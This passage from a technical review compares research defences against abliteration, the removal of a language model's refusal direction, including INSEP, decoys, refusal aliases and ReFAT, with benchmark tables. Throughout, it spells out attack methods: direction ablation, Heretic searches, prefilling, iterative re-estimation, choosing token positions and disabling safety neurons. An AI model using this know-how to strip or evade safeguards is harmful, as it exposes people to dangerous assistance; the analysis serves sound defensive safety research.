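Coalson and Hong measured how strongly Llama3-8B uses each direction by its cosine similarity with the model's activations. For the first five directions, the similarity on harmful prompts was 0.07 to 0.08, two to three times as high as on harmless ones. For directions six to ten, it was about zero. They infer that the later rounds pushed the model to refuse by other means, such as nonlinear operations, which a search for single directions can't capture. They leave this for future work.

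A simpler possibility is that by the sixth round the model already refused well enough with any one direction removed, so the search had nothing strong left to find and returned directions that hardly matter. The search has only a weak safeguard against this. It accepts a new unit-length direction if more than 0.00001 of its length lies outside the span of the earlier ones, so two almost identical directions can count as independent.

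The "ten directions" are counted by training round, and tests on the finished models also suggest that fewer than ten work as separate ways to refuse. In Llama3-8B, Gemma2-2B and Gemma2-9B, four to six directions per model reduced compliance on harmless prompts to below 80% when added alone, and only two or three reduced it to below 10%. Seven or eight per model were significantly more active on harmful prompts than on harmless ones, but even a very small difference can be statistically significant. The later rounds may not be needed, because on Gemma2-2B the average attack success rate under four jailbreaks fell from 54.8% to 1.2% by the seventh round.

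The prompt attacks AutoDAN and PAIR weakened the first five directions unevenly, cutting activity by 53% to 58% in the first two and by 25% to 45% in the next three. All five lost some activity, although Coalson and Hong describe the result as no attack suppressing all the directions at once. Enough activity remained for the model to refuse.

Another experiment is better evidence of redundancy because it used an attack that training never simulated. Coalson and Hong switched off "safety neurons", units in the network that matter a lot on harmful prompts and little on harmless ones. Three of the four original models reached an ASR of at least 85% with less than an 8% drop in accuracy on general tests. In the Fail-Closed versions, accuracy dropped by about 19% before ASR first passed 85%. An attacker could still remove much of the refusal this way, but the resulting model would be noticeably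 worse.

### Refusals that explain first

Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, change only the training data. They suspect abliteration works well because ordinary refusals are short and nearly identical, which concentrates the internal signal for refusal in one place. Longer, more varied refusals might spread it out.

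Researchers collected 4,289 harmful prompts and had GPT-4o write a refusal to each in three parts: a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal, and a short ethical reason. If someone asks a model trained on these refusals how to spoof an email address for phishing, it explains what spoofing is, declines, and then describes the harm phishing does. The researchers added 5,711 ordinary instructions paired with helpful answers and fine-tuned three chat models on the combined data.

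For the attack, they calculated new directions on each tuned model, which *Fool's Gold* (2026) treats as a condition of a fair test. They tried every layer and several token positions, and kept the direction whose removal lowered refusals most while leaving at least 70% of replies coherent. Refusal rates on 550 harmful questions and MMLU scores were:

| Measure | Llama-2 7B | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
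|---|---|---|---|
| Refused after abliteration, original model (%) | 20.7 | 15.1 | 13.6 |
| Refused after abliteration, extended refusals (%) | 92.7 | 90.9 | 96.7 |
| MMLU, original model | 47.5 | 65.6 | 60.9 |
| MMLU, extended refusals | 46.4 | 65.0 | 59.6 |
| MMLU, extended refusals after abliteration | 41.8 | 64.5 | 54.4 |

Before any attack, the tuned models refused all 550 questions and lost about one point on MMLU. They also became slightly worse at predicting ordinary web text. Abu Shairah and colleagues did not test over-refusal, so the effect on harmless requests that look dangerous is unknown. They acknowledge that users may find the long refusals tiresome.

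### What the 90% figures count

The paper's "refusal score" comes from a judge model that rates each reply as safe or unsafe, so it doesn't count refusals directly. This matters more here than for most defences because the tuned models open with a neutral overview before refusing. If abliteration removed the refusal and left only the overview, the judge would probably still rate the reply as safe. That may be a good outcome, but it wouldn't show that the model can still refuse. Some of Llama-2's safe replies may also have been gibberish, since 10.9% of its replies after abliteration were incoherent.

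Abu Shairah and colleagues checked the scores with Llama Guard, a separate safety classifier, and got 90.4%, 94.6% and 89.3%. They say the two judges differ by at most 4 points, but the gap for the smallest model is 7.4 points. The defence looks strong under either judge, but both measure safety, so the Llama Guard scores don't show how many replies were refusals.

The experiment also didn't include a model fine-tuned on the same harmful prompts with ordinary short refusals for comparison. Such training alone made some models more resistant to ablation in the ReFAT experiments, so we can't tell how much of the improvement here comes from the longer wording.

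As evidence that the refusal signal has spread out, Abu Shairah and colleagues measured the distance between the average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. Abliteration reduced this distance less in the tuned models than in the originals, and they argue that the tuned models keep refusing because the two kinds of prompt stay further apart. But distance alone can't explain the result. After abliteration, the tuned Llama-2 had a smaller distance than the original (61.0 versus 83.3) but refused more of the questions (92.7% versus 20.7%).

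### Redundancy or a moved target?

The attack may miss an extended refusal because the refusal comes too late in the response. The attack computes its direction from activations on the prompt, when an ordinary model is about to write "I cannot". A tuned model starts with an explanation whether the prompt is harmful or harmless, and declines the harmful ones only some sentences later. The direction might then capture the topic of the prompt and miss most of what produces the refusal. Brugere and colleagues raise the related concern that the method spreads refusal over many token positions but was tested only against the usual difference in means.

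The Qwen2.5 3B result fits this explanation. Abliteration lowered the model's refusal rate from 100% to 90.9%, the largest drop of the three models, but 98.7% of its replies were still coherent and it lost only half a point on MMLU. If refusal had become entangled with general abilities, as the paper proposes, removing its direction should have done more damage. The other two models lost about five points each, so entanglement may partly explain their results. Estimating directions from the answers as well as the prompts would help to separate the two explanations.

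Fail-Closed Alignment provides better evidence of real redundancy. Removing one new direction had almost no effect on three of the four models, and the neuron experiment used an attack that the models had not been trained against. But removing one direction can't show how many others remain. A more demanding test would apply the defender's own loop to the finished model, searching for a new direction after each removal until the model either stops refusing or becomes too damaged to use. The number of rounds and the damage along the way would measure redundancy much more directly than the ten directions from training do.

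Neither paper reports such a test, and the benchmark by Brugere and colleagues includes neither method. Their survey notes that the extended-refusal paper tested its method against one abliteration attack, did not compare it with other defences and did not repeat training with different random seeds.

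## Can the refusal direction be made hard to find instead?

ReFAT, DeepRefusal, ART and Fail-Closed Alignment all prepare a model for the removal of its refusal direction. A defender can also try to make the attacker's estimate of that direction inaccurate, so that the attacker removes something the model doesn't need to refuse. INSEP, proposed by Brugere and colleagues, does this by fine-tuning the model until harmful and harmless prompts look alike along the direction an attacker would estimate. Two other methods, refusal aliases and decoys, edit the weights without safety fine-tuning.

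Brugere and colleagues argue that training against simulated ablation makes a model's robustness depend on the estimate of the refusal direction used in training. Harmful and harmless activations stay easy to tell apart, so an attacker can estimate another direction from different prompts, or at a different layer or token position. DeepRefusal's results on Llama-2 7B support this, because removing a newly estimated direction worked when removing the original one did not. But the argument doesn't always hold, since DeepRefusal's protection on Llama-3 8B extended beyond the direction used in training.

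### How INSEP measures what the attacker sees

INSEP's main loss measures how far apart the two kinds of prompt lie along r, the difference-in-means direction. For each prompt, Brugere and colleagues take the activation h at the last token and calculate p = h·r. Then

separability = (average p on harmful prompts - average p on harmless prompts)² / (variance of p on harmful prompts + variance of p on harmless prompts)

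Suppose p averages 5 on harmful prompts and 1 on harmless ones, with a variance of 1 in each group. The separability is 4²/2 = 8. If training moves the averages to 3.2 and 2.8, the separability drops to 0.4²/2 = 0.08. Shrinking all the activations doesn't lower it, because halving them divides both the squared gap and the variances by 4, so the ratio stays at 8.

They recalculate r from every batch, because an attacker would also estimate it on the current weights. They measure separability at every layer, and by default the loss uses only the layer with the highest separability.

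The choice of prompts also matters, because some harmful prompts stand out more than others. At each step, Brugere and colleagues draw 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts and keep the 64 of each that are easiest to separate. They have to fix an axis before choosing, because a space with more dimensions than prompts always has some direction that separates two groups perfectly. To find the axis, they whiten the activations, rescaling them so that they vary equally in every direction, and take the axis along which the harmful prompts lie furthest from the harmless average.

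Each prompt is now a single number on that axis. According to their proof sketch, if all prompts of one kind are sorted by this number, the best 64 are always consecutive. There are 65 possible runs of 64 for each kind, so the search compares 65 × 65 = 4,225 pairs of runs instead of about 10³⁷ subsets per kind.

### Keeping the model's behaviour

A model could reach a low separability by treating every prompt the same way. Brugere and colleagues therefore add three terms that hold its behaviour in place. With their default weights, the whole loss is

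L = 4 × (separability / separability before training)

\+ 4 × [-log P(original refusal | harmful prompt)]

\+ 2 × [-log P(original answer | harmless prompt)]

\+ 2 × [-log P(original refusal | harmful prompt, agreeable opening)]

The model generates the refusals and answers before training. Brugere and colleagues drop the cases where it answered a harmful prompt or refused a harmless one, so that it doesn't learn to repeat those mistakes.

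INSEP's last term trains the model to resist prefilling, using openings such as "Sure, here is" drawn at random from a pool of 86. The test uses different openings. Qi and colleagues trained on up to 100 tokens of an actual harmful answer, so INSEP gives the model less practice at stopping once harmful content has begun.

Training takes 150 steps and changes only an adapter, a small set of weights added to the matrices that write to the residual stream. Brugere and colleagues do not ablate anything during training. They reason that if the model still refuses while the two kinds of prompt overlap along r, its refusals must depend on something other than r, so removing r will do little to weaken them. The loss does not specify what else the refusals should depend on.

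### What training does to the activations

On Llama-3.2-1B, they measured the overlap with AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher along a direction than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. They also measured harm with StrongREJECT, a classifier that scores replies from 0 to 1. These harm scores are not comparable with ASR. The AUCs and distances are for layer 8, on prompts that they had not used to estimate the directions:

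| Measurement | Before INSEP | After INSEP |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance between the two averages | 5.06 | 0.05 |
| AUC along the difference in means | 0.997 | 0.488 |
| AUC along the whitened direction | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Harm after ablating the difference in means | 0.540 | 0.032 |
| Harm after ablating the whitened direction | 0.395 | 0.036 |

The distance shrinks about tenfold. The paper describes it as falling by two orders of magnitude, but that figure is for the squared distance. The AUC of 0.488 is also at the favourable end of the results. In another measurement, three separately trained INSEP models had AUCs of 0.53 to 0.59, so the overlap is not quite complete.

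The whitened direction comes from linear discriminant analysis, a standard way to separate two groups. It adjusts the difference in means to give less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot. Suppose, in two dimensions, that the class averages differ by (1, 0.1), and that activations within each class have a standard deviation of 10 along the first axis and 0.01 along the second. The difference in means points almost entirely along the first axis, where the classes overlap heavily because their averages are only a tenth of a standard deviation apart. Along the second axis the averages are ten standard deviations apart, which is enough to classify nearly every prompt correctly.

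INSEP seems to produce something similar. In one run, the gap along the difference in means shrank from 2.13 to 0.09, while the spread grew from 0.39 to 1.33. Training six times as long brought the two averages closer together even after the activations were rescaled for their spread, but the whitened direction still had an AUC of 0.996.

### Why separating prompts is different from causing refusals

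A direction can identify harmful prompts almost perfectly even when removing it has little effect on refusal. A model's activations record many things about a prompt, including its topic and vocabulary, and harmful prompts differ from harmless ones in all of these. A direction that registers talk of weapons would therefore separate the two groups well even if later layers never used it to produce a refusal. AUC measures whether the information is present, but only an intervention such as ablation can show whether the model uses it to refuse.

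Brugere and colleagues give two pieces of evidence that the whitened direction mostly reflects content. It already separates the prompts at the first layer, before the model has done much processing. In the original model, it also separates them slightly better than the difference in means does, yet ablating it causes less harm (0.395 compared with 0.540). It still plays some part in refusal in that model, because harm without any attack was only 0.08. After INSEP, neither direction helps the attacker much.

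After training, an attacker can still use the difference in means to find roughly the same direction each time. Estimates from separate sets of 300 prompts had a cosine similarity of 0.99 before training. Afterward, the average was about 0.8, with wide variation, but unrelated directions in a space this large would have a similarity near zero. The direction is much weaker and no longer controls refusal, which fits INSEP's aim better than the idea that it has become impossible to find.

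### Testing each term

To see which parts of the loss matter, Brugere and colleagues retrained Qwen2.5-7B without each of them. They summarize each model with a composite score:

composite = (1 - average harm) × (lowest of coherence, directness and 1 - over-refusal) × (share of MMLU score kept)

Coherence is the share of replies that are well-formed text, and directness is the share that address the question asked. Average harm covers five attacks, including ordinary ablation, prefilling and Heretic, a tool that automatically searches for an effective way to abliterate a model. The table gives the composite and three of the harm scores:

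| Training | Composite | Ablation | Heretic | Prefilling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full loss | 0.878 | 0.052 | 0.076 | 0.022 |
| Random prompts and layers | 0.856 | 0.110 | 0.066 | 0.027 |
| No refusal term | 0.798 | 0.263 | 0.156 | 0.008 |
| No prefill term | 0.774 | 0.270 | 0.181 | 0.062 |
| No separability term | 0.705 | 0.381 | 0.439 | 0.010 |
| No separability term, random prompts and layers | 0.692 | 0.430 | 0.381 | 0.009 |
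| No term for harmless answers | 0.486 | 0.030 | 0.063 | 0.010 |

The separability term protects most against ablation, but the other terms also contribute a lot. The undefended model has a harm score of 0.801 under ablation. Training without the separability term lowers this to 0.430, about half of the improvement from training with all the terms.

Training the model to refuse after an agreeable opening also helps more against ablation than against prefilling. Removing this prefill term raises harm under ablation from 0.052 to 0.270, but harm under prefilling only from 0.022 to 0.062. This may be because the training gives the model more ways to reach a refusal, some of which survive ablation. Choosing the most separable prompts and layers matters less. Choosing them at random lowers the composite score by 0.022, which is not much more than the uncertainty in the two scores.

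The model trained without the term for harmless answers has the lowest harm under ablation in the table, which would look like an improvement on its own, but only 58% of its replies are direct and 59% are coherent. The scores also vary between training runs. In the main comparison, INSEP with the same settings scored 0.171 for harm under Heretic instead of 0.076.

### Where an attacker could still look

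INSEP has a weakness similar to the one Brugere and colleagues find in simulated ablation. INSEP reduces separability only at the last token of the prompt, while the attack Arditi and colleagues described tries several positions near the end. On Llama-3.2-1B, harm was 0.039 when the attack used the last token and 0.128 when it used the token before it. Worst-case harm reached 0.328 when the attacker could search over layers and the last five positions together. Training on all five positions lowered this to 0.133 but took 500 steps instead of 150.

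The choice of prompts seems to matter less. The prompts used in the main attacks largely overlapped INSEP's training data, which favours the defence. But when Brugere and colleagues estimated the direction from CatQA, a collection they had kept out of training, harm was still only 0.033, compared with 0.489 for the undefended model. They ran that test on one small model with one kind of attack.

They did not test an attacker who optimizes a direction on the defended model, as Coalson and Hong did with RDO. This attack searches directly for a direction whose removal stops refusals, so it doesn't need harmful and harmless prompts to have different average activations. A nonlinear attack might also work, since nonlinear classifiers could still tell the prompts apart. Fine-tuning also remains effective. After 100 steps on harmful data, the INSEP model's harm score was 0.717, compared with 0.727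 for the undefended model.

### Refusal aliases

Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, disguises the refusal signal by editing the weights directly. The method, AMRA, changes the matrices that write to the residual stream so that a signal along the refusal direction r comes out along a random vector a, its alias. In the simplest case, the edited matrix is

W' = W - r(rᵀW) + a(rᵀW)

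The first two terms are the formula for abliteration, so the defender in effect abliterates the matrix and then writes the removed signal back in another direction. In the earlier example, abliteration removed a component of 3 along r and left an output of (3.2, -2.4). With an alias of (0.1, -0.2), AMRA adds 3 × (0.1, -0.2) to this output and gets (3.5, -3.0).

The alias would change what later layers compute, so Truong also corrects the matrices that read from the residual stream. He runs the model with and without the aliases, compares the activations that reach each matrix, and calculates a small correction that keeps the matrix's output close to the original. The correction covers only the main directions of change, so some noise remains.

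For the test, he estimated a new direction on the edited models and removed it. His refusal score is higher when a model retains more of its refusal behaviour, and its points are not percentage points:

| Model | No attack, original → AMRA | After abliteration, original → AMRA | Gain after abliteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 10.03 → 10.24 | 5.69 → 7.85 | 2.16 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.12 → 7.20 | -16.01 → -1.31 | 14.70 |

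*LLM Abliteration Prevention Via Refusal Aliases*, Truong's conference abstract of the same work, reports the same 2.16-point gain but lists the model as Llama-3.1-8B.

Abliteration lowered the score by 4.3 points on the original Llama and 2.4 on the edited one. It lowered the score by 23.1 points on the original Gemma and 8.5 on the edited one. AMRA prevented about half of the loss on Llama and nearly two thirds on Gemma, but Gemma's score still ended up below zero. It is unclear how many more harmful requests the edited models would refuse. The paper's main table includes ASRs, but they appear to describe models that nobody has attacked, since the undefended models have an ASR of just 2%.

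Llama lost little general ability. Its MMLU score fell from 69.1 to 68.8 and its GSM8K score from 70.2 to 68.8. Gemma lost much more, with MMLU falling from 74.1 to 69.3 and GSM8K from 56.2 to 33.6. Truong attributes this to the larger edits his search selected for Gemma, which replace four directions per matrix instead of one. When Brugere and colleagues retested AMRA, several models with low harm scores gave incoherent or evasive replies.

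An alias is still a direction that carries the same signal as before, so a new difference in means can in principle pick it up. Truong tested only one attack and acknowledges that repeated searches or nonlinear methods might get around the alias.

### Decoys

Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026), in *Decoy Direction Optimization*, leave the refusal signal where it is and add a much stronger signal to distract the attacker. Their method, DDO, uses neurons in the feed-forward part of a layer. Each neuron reads from the residual stream, calculates a single number, and writes a fixed vector multiplied by that number. In the version with the main results, Muhamed and colleagues take one neuron per chosen layer that contributes little to the output. They make it read the refusal direction and write along a decoy direction u, at right angles to it:

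decoy = s × βa² × σ(βa) × u

Here a is the strength of the refusal signal, s and β are constants, and σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. When both constants are 1, the decoy has a strength of 8.6 at a = 3 and 0.4 at a = -3. Harmful prompts therefore produce a large decoy, while most harmless prompts produce a small one, so the decoy dominates the difference in means.

For example, suppose harmful prompts add 3 along the refusal axis and 30 along the decoy axis. The attacker's difference in means is (3, 30), or about (0.10, 0.995) after dividing by its length. If a later layer then writes a refusal signal of (3, 0), ablating the attacker's direction changes it to (2.97, -0.30), which keeps 99% of the signal along the refusal axis.

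Muhamed and colleagues prove an upper limit on how much the attacker's direction can overlap with refusal. With a single direction, the limit is the length of the contrast's refusal part divided by the contrast's total length, about 0.10 in this example. But a small overlap doesn't guarantee that refusal survives. If the full decoy is still present, the activation is (3, 30), and removing its component along the attacker's direction removes both signals. The decoy protects refusal best when ablation removes the decoy before later layers write the refusal signal. That may partly explain why DDO works better on some models with the decoys placed before the layers that control refusal.

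DDO trains the decoy directions on 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, with all the original weights frozen. The loss has four terms. The first rewards refusals of harmful prompts, and the second keeps answers to harmless ones close to the original model's. For the third, DDO estimates a difference in means on the current model, ablates it, and penalizes any change in the output. This is also simulated ablation, but it trains the decoys instead of the model's refusals. The fourth makes words such as "Sorry" more likely than "Sure" as the first token. Without it, training can produce replies that begin by agreeing and then turn into refusals.

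On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, standard ablation had an attack success rate (ASR) of 85.1% without DDO and 1.8% with it. Random decoys lowered the ASR only to 72.3%. Leaving the simulated ablation out of DDO raised the ASR from 1.8% to 43.2%, and leaving out the first-token term raised it to 41.8%.

The drop from 88.7% to 18% in the paper's abstract is for the same model under Heretic, counting the most successful of 200 trials. Standard ablation stayed below 10% on all six model families in the main tests. Muhamed and colleagues did not test prefilling attacks, an important gap because DDO relies heavily on the first token, which a prefill supplies.

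DDO had a modest effect on ordinary use. Llama's MMLU score fell from 68.1 to 66.8, its MT-Bench score from 7.9 to 7.4, and the share of harmless XSTest requests it answered from 94.8% to 91.6%. Also removing a direction linked to over-refusal raised the XSTest figure to 99.2%, but ASR under Heretic rose to 22.3%. One optimization run takes about two minutes on an A100. The claim that DDO needs 30 to 450 times less compute than trained defences is based on single runs, but the researchers try 15 settings in each of two modes for every model, which would take about an hour.

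### Attackers who know about the decoys

An attacker who knows about the decoys can estimate a direction, remove it, and repeat the process on what remains. After up to eight rounds, ASR reached 65% against a version of DDO designed to resist repeated estimation, compared with 58% against the best trained defence in the same test. The attacked model still gave coherent replies, although its MT-Bench score fell as low as 5.8. Removing several directions at once also helps the attacker. In one test, ASR rose from 4% with one direction to 39% with sixteen. Spreading the decoys over more directions reduces this weakness, but it makes each decoy weaker, so they protect less well against ordinary ablation.

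Attackers might also look for the edited neurons and disable them. The attempts that Muhamed and colleagues tested recovered only part of the harmful behaviour, because the decoys also corrupted the estimate used to find the neurons.

The shape of the decoy signal seems to matter. Muhamed and colleagues also tried disguises whose signal is proportional to the original, such as rotating the refusal direction. An attacker who re-estimated the direction reached an ASR of 68% against rotation and 92% against another such disguise. The study didn't test AMRA, but AMRA's aliases are also proportional to the original signal, which is a reason to doubt that they would withstand a more persistent attacker.

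Truong warns that AMRA is useless if attackers can get the original weights, because they can abliterate those instead. Muhamed and colleagues also assume that attackers don't have the original model. Yet they present DDO partly as a tool for hosting platforms and others who redistribute models, and the originals of those models are often already public. DDO and AMRA take little time and few resources to apply to existing models, but both can only protect a model whose unprotected weights have never been released.

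## Do the defences hold when someone else tests them?

The teams that built these defences also ran most of the tests described so far. The largest exception is in the INSEP paper, where Brugere and colleagues retrained six other published defences and attacked all of them in the same way. INSEP came first by a wide margin. ART's results ranged from nearly perfect to worse than no defence, depending on the model, and ReFAT left models more harmful on average than no defence did. This is an outside test only of the six other defences, and some results depend on how the researchers rebuilt them. A second comparison, by Muhamed and colleagues, contradicts the result on ReFAT.

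### How the benchmark works

The benchmark tests seven defences on eight chat models from six families, with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters. INSEP, ReFAT, ART and AMRA target abliteration. Targeted LAT, Circuit Breakers and Booster, which trains a model to resist harmful fine-tuning, are broader. Brugere and colleagues trained each defence three times on each model, with different random seeds. AMRA has no result on Microsoft's Phi-4 because it edits three attention matrices that Phi-4 merges into one.

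Each defended model then faced plain ablation, Heretic, prefilling and two further attacks:

- Affine concept editing (ACE) removes the difference in means and adds an offset based on the average activation on harmless prompts.
- The self-organizing map attack (SOM) sorts the harmful activations into clusters and removes several local directions instead of one overall direction.
For plain ablation, ACE and SOM, the researchers also redrew the attacker's prompts three times. That gives 33 harm measurements for each defence on each model. The test questions come from CatQA, and StrongREJECT scores the replies.

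### Why low harm can be a bad sign

StrongREJECT gives a low score to any reply that doesn't help with the harmful request, including gibberish. The composite score from the previous section corrects for this by counting only the lowest of the three quality measures (coherence, directness and 1 - over-refusal), so a model can't make up for gibberish by rarely refusing harmless requests.

AMRA on Gemma-2-2B shows why this matters. Its average harm was 0.007, the lowest of any defence on that model. But only 17% of its replies addressed the question, and its MMLU score was 28.5, compared with 58.2 for the undefended model and 25 for guessing. Its composite is therefore

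0.993 × 0.170 × (0.285 / 0.582) = 0.083

On the same model, INSEP had a higher average harm score of 0.060, but its composite score was 0.850. LAT's harm score on Llama-3.2-1B was 0.003 because it refused almost everything, including 87% of harmless requests. Circuit Breakers had a harm score of 0.011 on Mistral-7B, but 38% of its replies were incoherent.

The quality measures appear to describe the defended model before any attack, while harm describes it afterwards. This is a sensible combination, because a model that breaks only when someone abliterates it is useless to the attacker but still works for ordinary users, who would all be affected if it were already broken at release. However, the composite treats a rise in harm from 0 to 0.1 as exactly as bad as refusing 10% of harmless requests, and many developers would disagree with that weighting.

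Brugere and colleagues calculate the composite in two ways, once with the average harm over the five attacks and once with the harm from the most successful one. These are the averages over the models:

| Defence | Mean harm | Composite, average attack | Composite, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.499 | 0.469 | 0.170 |
| INSEP | 0.083 | 0.799 | 0.741 |
| AMRA (seven models) | 0.162 | 0.378 | 0.326 |
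| LAT | 0.225 | 0.517 | 0.215 |
| Circuit Breakers | 0.308 | 0.563 | 0.323 |
| ART | 0.352 | 0.556 | 0.403 |
| Booster | 0.377 | 0.474 | 0.225 |
| ReFAT | 0.586 | 0.391 | 0.230 |

The last column is the best guide for open-weight models, because an attacker can try any attack offline and keep what works. LAT loses more than half of its score there, while INSEP loses only 7%.

INSEP also has weaknesses. On Mistral-7B, its harm was between 0.23 and 0.37 under every attack, and Circuit Breakers, despite its incoherent replies, narrowly beat it in the worst case, 0.581 to 0.559. Phi-4 refused 22% of harmless requests with INSEP and 10% without a defence.

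The choice of attack can reverse the ranking of defences. Under ACE, LAT was the safest defence, with an average harm of 0.043. Under plain ablation its harm was 0.436, barely below the 0.455 of the undefended models, even though both attacks start from a difference in means. Two papers that each tested LAT with a different one of these attacks would reach opposite conclusions about it.

Plain ablation was also a weak attack on some models. On the undefended Gemma-2-2B, it produced a harm score of only 0.121, compared with 0.847 for Heretic. On Phi-4, the figures were 0.097 and 0.840. A good result under plain ablation on these two models is therefore very weak evidence that a defence works.

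### ART on two models

ART's results on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-1B look as if they came from two different methods. These are the harm scores:

| Attack | Qwen2.5-7B, undefended | Qwen2.5-7B, ART | Llama-3.2-1B, undefended | Llama-3.2-1B, ART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ablation | 0.801 | 0.160 | 0.452 | 0.027 |
| ACE | 0.576 | 0.374 | 0.793 | 0.049 |
| SOM | 0.197 | 0.321 | 0.473 | 0.026 |
| Heretic | 0.847 | 0.598 | 0.832 | 0.035 |
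| Prefilling | 0.101 | 0.302 | 0.448 | 0.070 |

On Qwen2.5-7B, ART worked well against plain ablation, the attack most like the one used in its training. It worked much less well against Heretic, and it made the model more vulnerable to SOM and prefilling than it was with no defence.

The rise under prefilling is surprising, because ART trains on whole harmful answers and its paper reports that ASR under prefilling fell. In the benchmark, ART raised harm under prefilling on three models (Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-2B and Phi-4) and lowered it on the other five. The undefended versions of those three already resisted prefilling well, with harm of about 0.1. ART's loss doesn't train models to refuse after a harmful opening, so the training may have weakened their existing resistance.

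ART's average harm of 0.352 over all eight models mostly reflects an undertrained version of ART. Its published learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, is for training all of a model's weights. Brugere and colleagues trained a small adapter instead, and they acknowledge that the published rate is too low for one. They looked for a better rate on only two models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-7B, where ART lowered the average harm from 0.55 to 0.20. On the other six, they kept the published rate, and the average harm fell only from 0.48 to 0.40.

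### Replies that dodge the question

On Llama-3.2-1B, where ART seems to stop every attack, the ART-trained model scored 0.671 for directness, compared with 0.991 for the undefended model. About a third of its replies were evasive. When asked for help with a provocative blog headline, it replied that it wasn't sure what "controversial" meant. When asked for instructions to break into a corporate network, it replied that it didn't understand and then offered to help.

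To find out what such replies are, Brugere and colleagues labelled each of ART's replies to 500 harmful prompts twice, once by searching for stock refusal phrases and once with a judge model. The two methods gave different labels to 180 replies. They read all 180 and classed 163 as evasive, meaning that the reply contained no refusal phrase but didn't help either.

An evasive reply might amount to a refusal, or it might lead to a harmful answer. The researchers therefore continued the 163 conversations, either asking the model to go on or repeating the original request. None of the second replies was harmful. In 159 cases the model repeated its first reply word for word, and in the other four it gave a different evasive reply. They conclude that the evasion is a symptom of damage to the model and doesn't make it more likely to help.

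This is reassuring, but those replies are only a third of the sample. Both methods classified another 313 replies as non-refusals, and the researchers did not read those. Since ART's harm scores on this model are close to zero, most of them were probably vague or off-topic rather than dangerous. Only eight of the 500 replies contained a stock refusal phrase. ART seems to have trained this model to avoid answering requests without refusing them, which ART's loss allows.

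In the same exercise, 37 of INSEP's replies to the 500 prompts gave harmful help that the judge model had recorded as a refusal. One advised the user to consider the law and then explained how to steal a neighbour's Christmas decorations. These errors do not affect the harm scores, which come from StrongREJECT, but they show that INSEP's replies were not all refusals either.

### Attackers who read other tokens

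In the main benchmark, the attacker estimates the refusal direction only at the last token of the prompt, but other positions can work better. On the undefended Llama-3.2-1B, plain ablation produced a harm score of 0.453 with the direction from the last token and 0.763 with the direction from the token before it.

Brugere and colleagues therefore repeated plain ablation, ACE and SOM on this model and let the attacker choose among the last five positions. The table compares the highest harm from these three attacks in the main benchmark with the highest harm in the new test:

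| Defence | Last token only | Best of five positions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.793 | 0.795 |
| Circuit Breakers | 0.135 | 0.776 |
| ART | 0.049 | 0.538 |
| INSEP | 0.146 | 0.328 |
| INSEP, trained on all five positions | not reported | 0.133 |

Under this attack, Circuit Breakers lost almost all of its protection, and ART no longer gave near-perfect results. Harm more than doubled with INSEP unless the researchers had trained it for the attack. They did not try such training with ART because ART does not adapt to it easily.

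ART's collapse may be partly due to how the main attacks choose a layer. They try each layer, count how many replies still contain a stock refusal phrase, and add a penalty for damage to the model. This works when a model refuses in the usual words, but the ART model hardly ever used them. The count would therefore have been close to zero at every layer and could not have helped the attacker choose one. Heretic's search also relies on an indirect measure of refusal. The paper doesn't discuss this explanation, but if it is right, ART's scores of 0.03 to 0.05 reflect badly aimed attacks as much as a strong defence.

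### Did ReFAT fail, or did the copy of it fail?

ReFAT did worse than no defence on five of the eight models by composite score, and its mean harm was 0.586, compared with 0.499 for the undefended models. On Qwen2.5-7B, harm under prefilling rose from 0.101 to 0.528. Prefilling doesn't alter the refusal direction, so in this version the training itself seems to have weakened ordinary refusal. When the researchers added INSEP's prefill term to ReFAT's loss, harm under prefilling fell to 0.199, still about twice the undefended figure.

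ReFAT has no official code, so Brugere and colleagues rebuilt it from the paper. Coalson and Hong, who also cited the missing code, left ReFAT out after failing to reproduce its results. Two failures to rebuild a method from its description are good evidence that the description is incomplete or the method is fragile, but weaker evidence that the original results were wrong.

The rebuilt version also differs from the original in ways that could affect its results. It used BeaverTails for its refusals, while Coalson and Hong report that ReFAT used a set of harmful prompts from the Circuit Breakers project. The best of 100 combinations of settings tried on Qwen2.5-7B had a composite score of 0.398, below the undefended model's 0.503, but the search didn't vary the data or the learning rate.

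Muhamed and colleagues got quite different results. For Llama-3-8B they used a publicly released ReFAT model, and for five other models they trained their own with a small search over settings. The table gives the ASR under ablation, averaged over four versions of the attack, and the MT-Bench score for conversation before any attack:

| Model | ASR (%), undefended → ReFAT | MT-Bench, undefended → ReFAT |
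|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 85.1 → 4.4 | 7.9 → 7.4 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 84.9 → 0.0 | 7.9 → 6.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.7 → 8.4 | 6.8 → 6.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 66.5 → 7.4 | 8.4 → 7.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 86.3 → 57.6 | 7.5 → 6.6 |
| GLM-4-9B | 87.0 → 52.9 | 7.8 → 2.8 |

Here ReFAT helped on every model, and a great deal on four. The result on Llama-3-8B is close to the 10.4% in the original paper, but the result on Mistral-7B is far from the original 21.1%. The effect on harmless requests also differs. The released Llama model answered 60.4% of the harmless XSTest requests, compared with 94.8% for the undefended model, whereas the versions in the INSEP benchmark refused slightly fewer harmless requests than the originals. The two teams have in effect tested different defences, since one team's ReFAT refuses too much and the other's too little.

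Even the favourable results weaken under stronger attacks. On the released Llama model, Heretic reached an ASR of 85.3%, almost the same as the 88.7% for the undefended model. An attacker who repeatedly estimated and removed new directions reached 60%. After the first of these rounds, the model's MT-Bench score had fallen to 2.5, so some of its low ASR under ablation came from broken replies. Broken replies still protect against misuse, but they don't show that the model keeps refusing.

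ReFAT can probably protect against plain ablation when the training goes well, but nobody appears to have published a dependable way to make it go well. Results from both teams suggest that it offers little protection against an automated search. In the INSEP benchmark, Heretic's average harm was 0.704 with ReFAT and 0.820 without it.

### One defence, several figures

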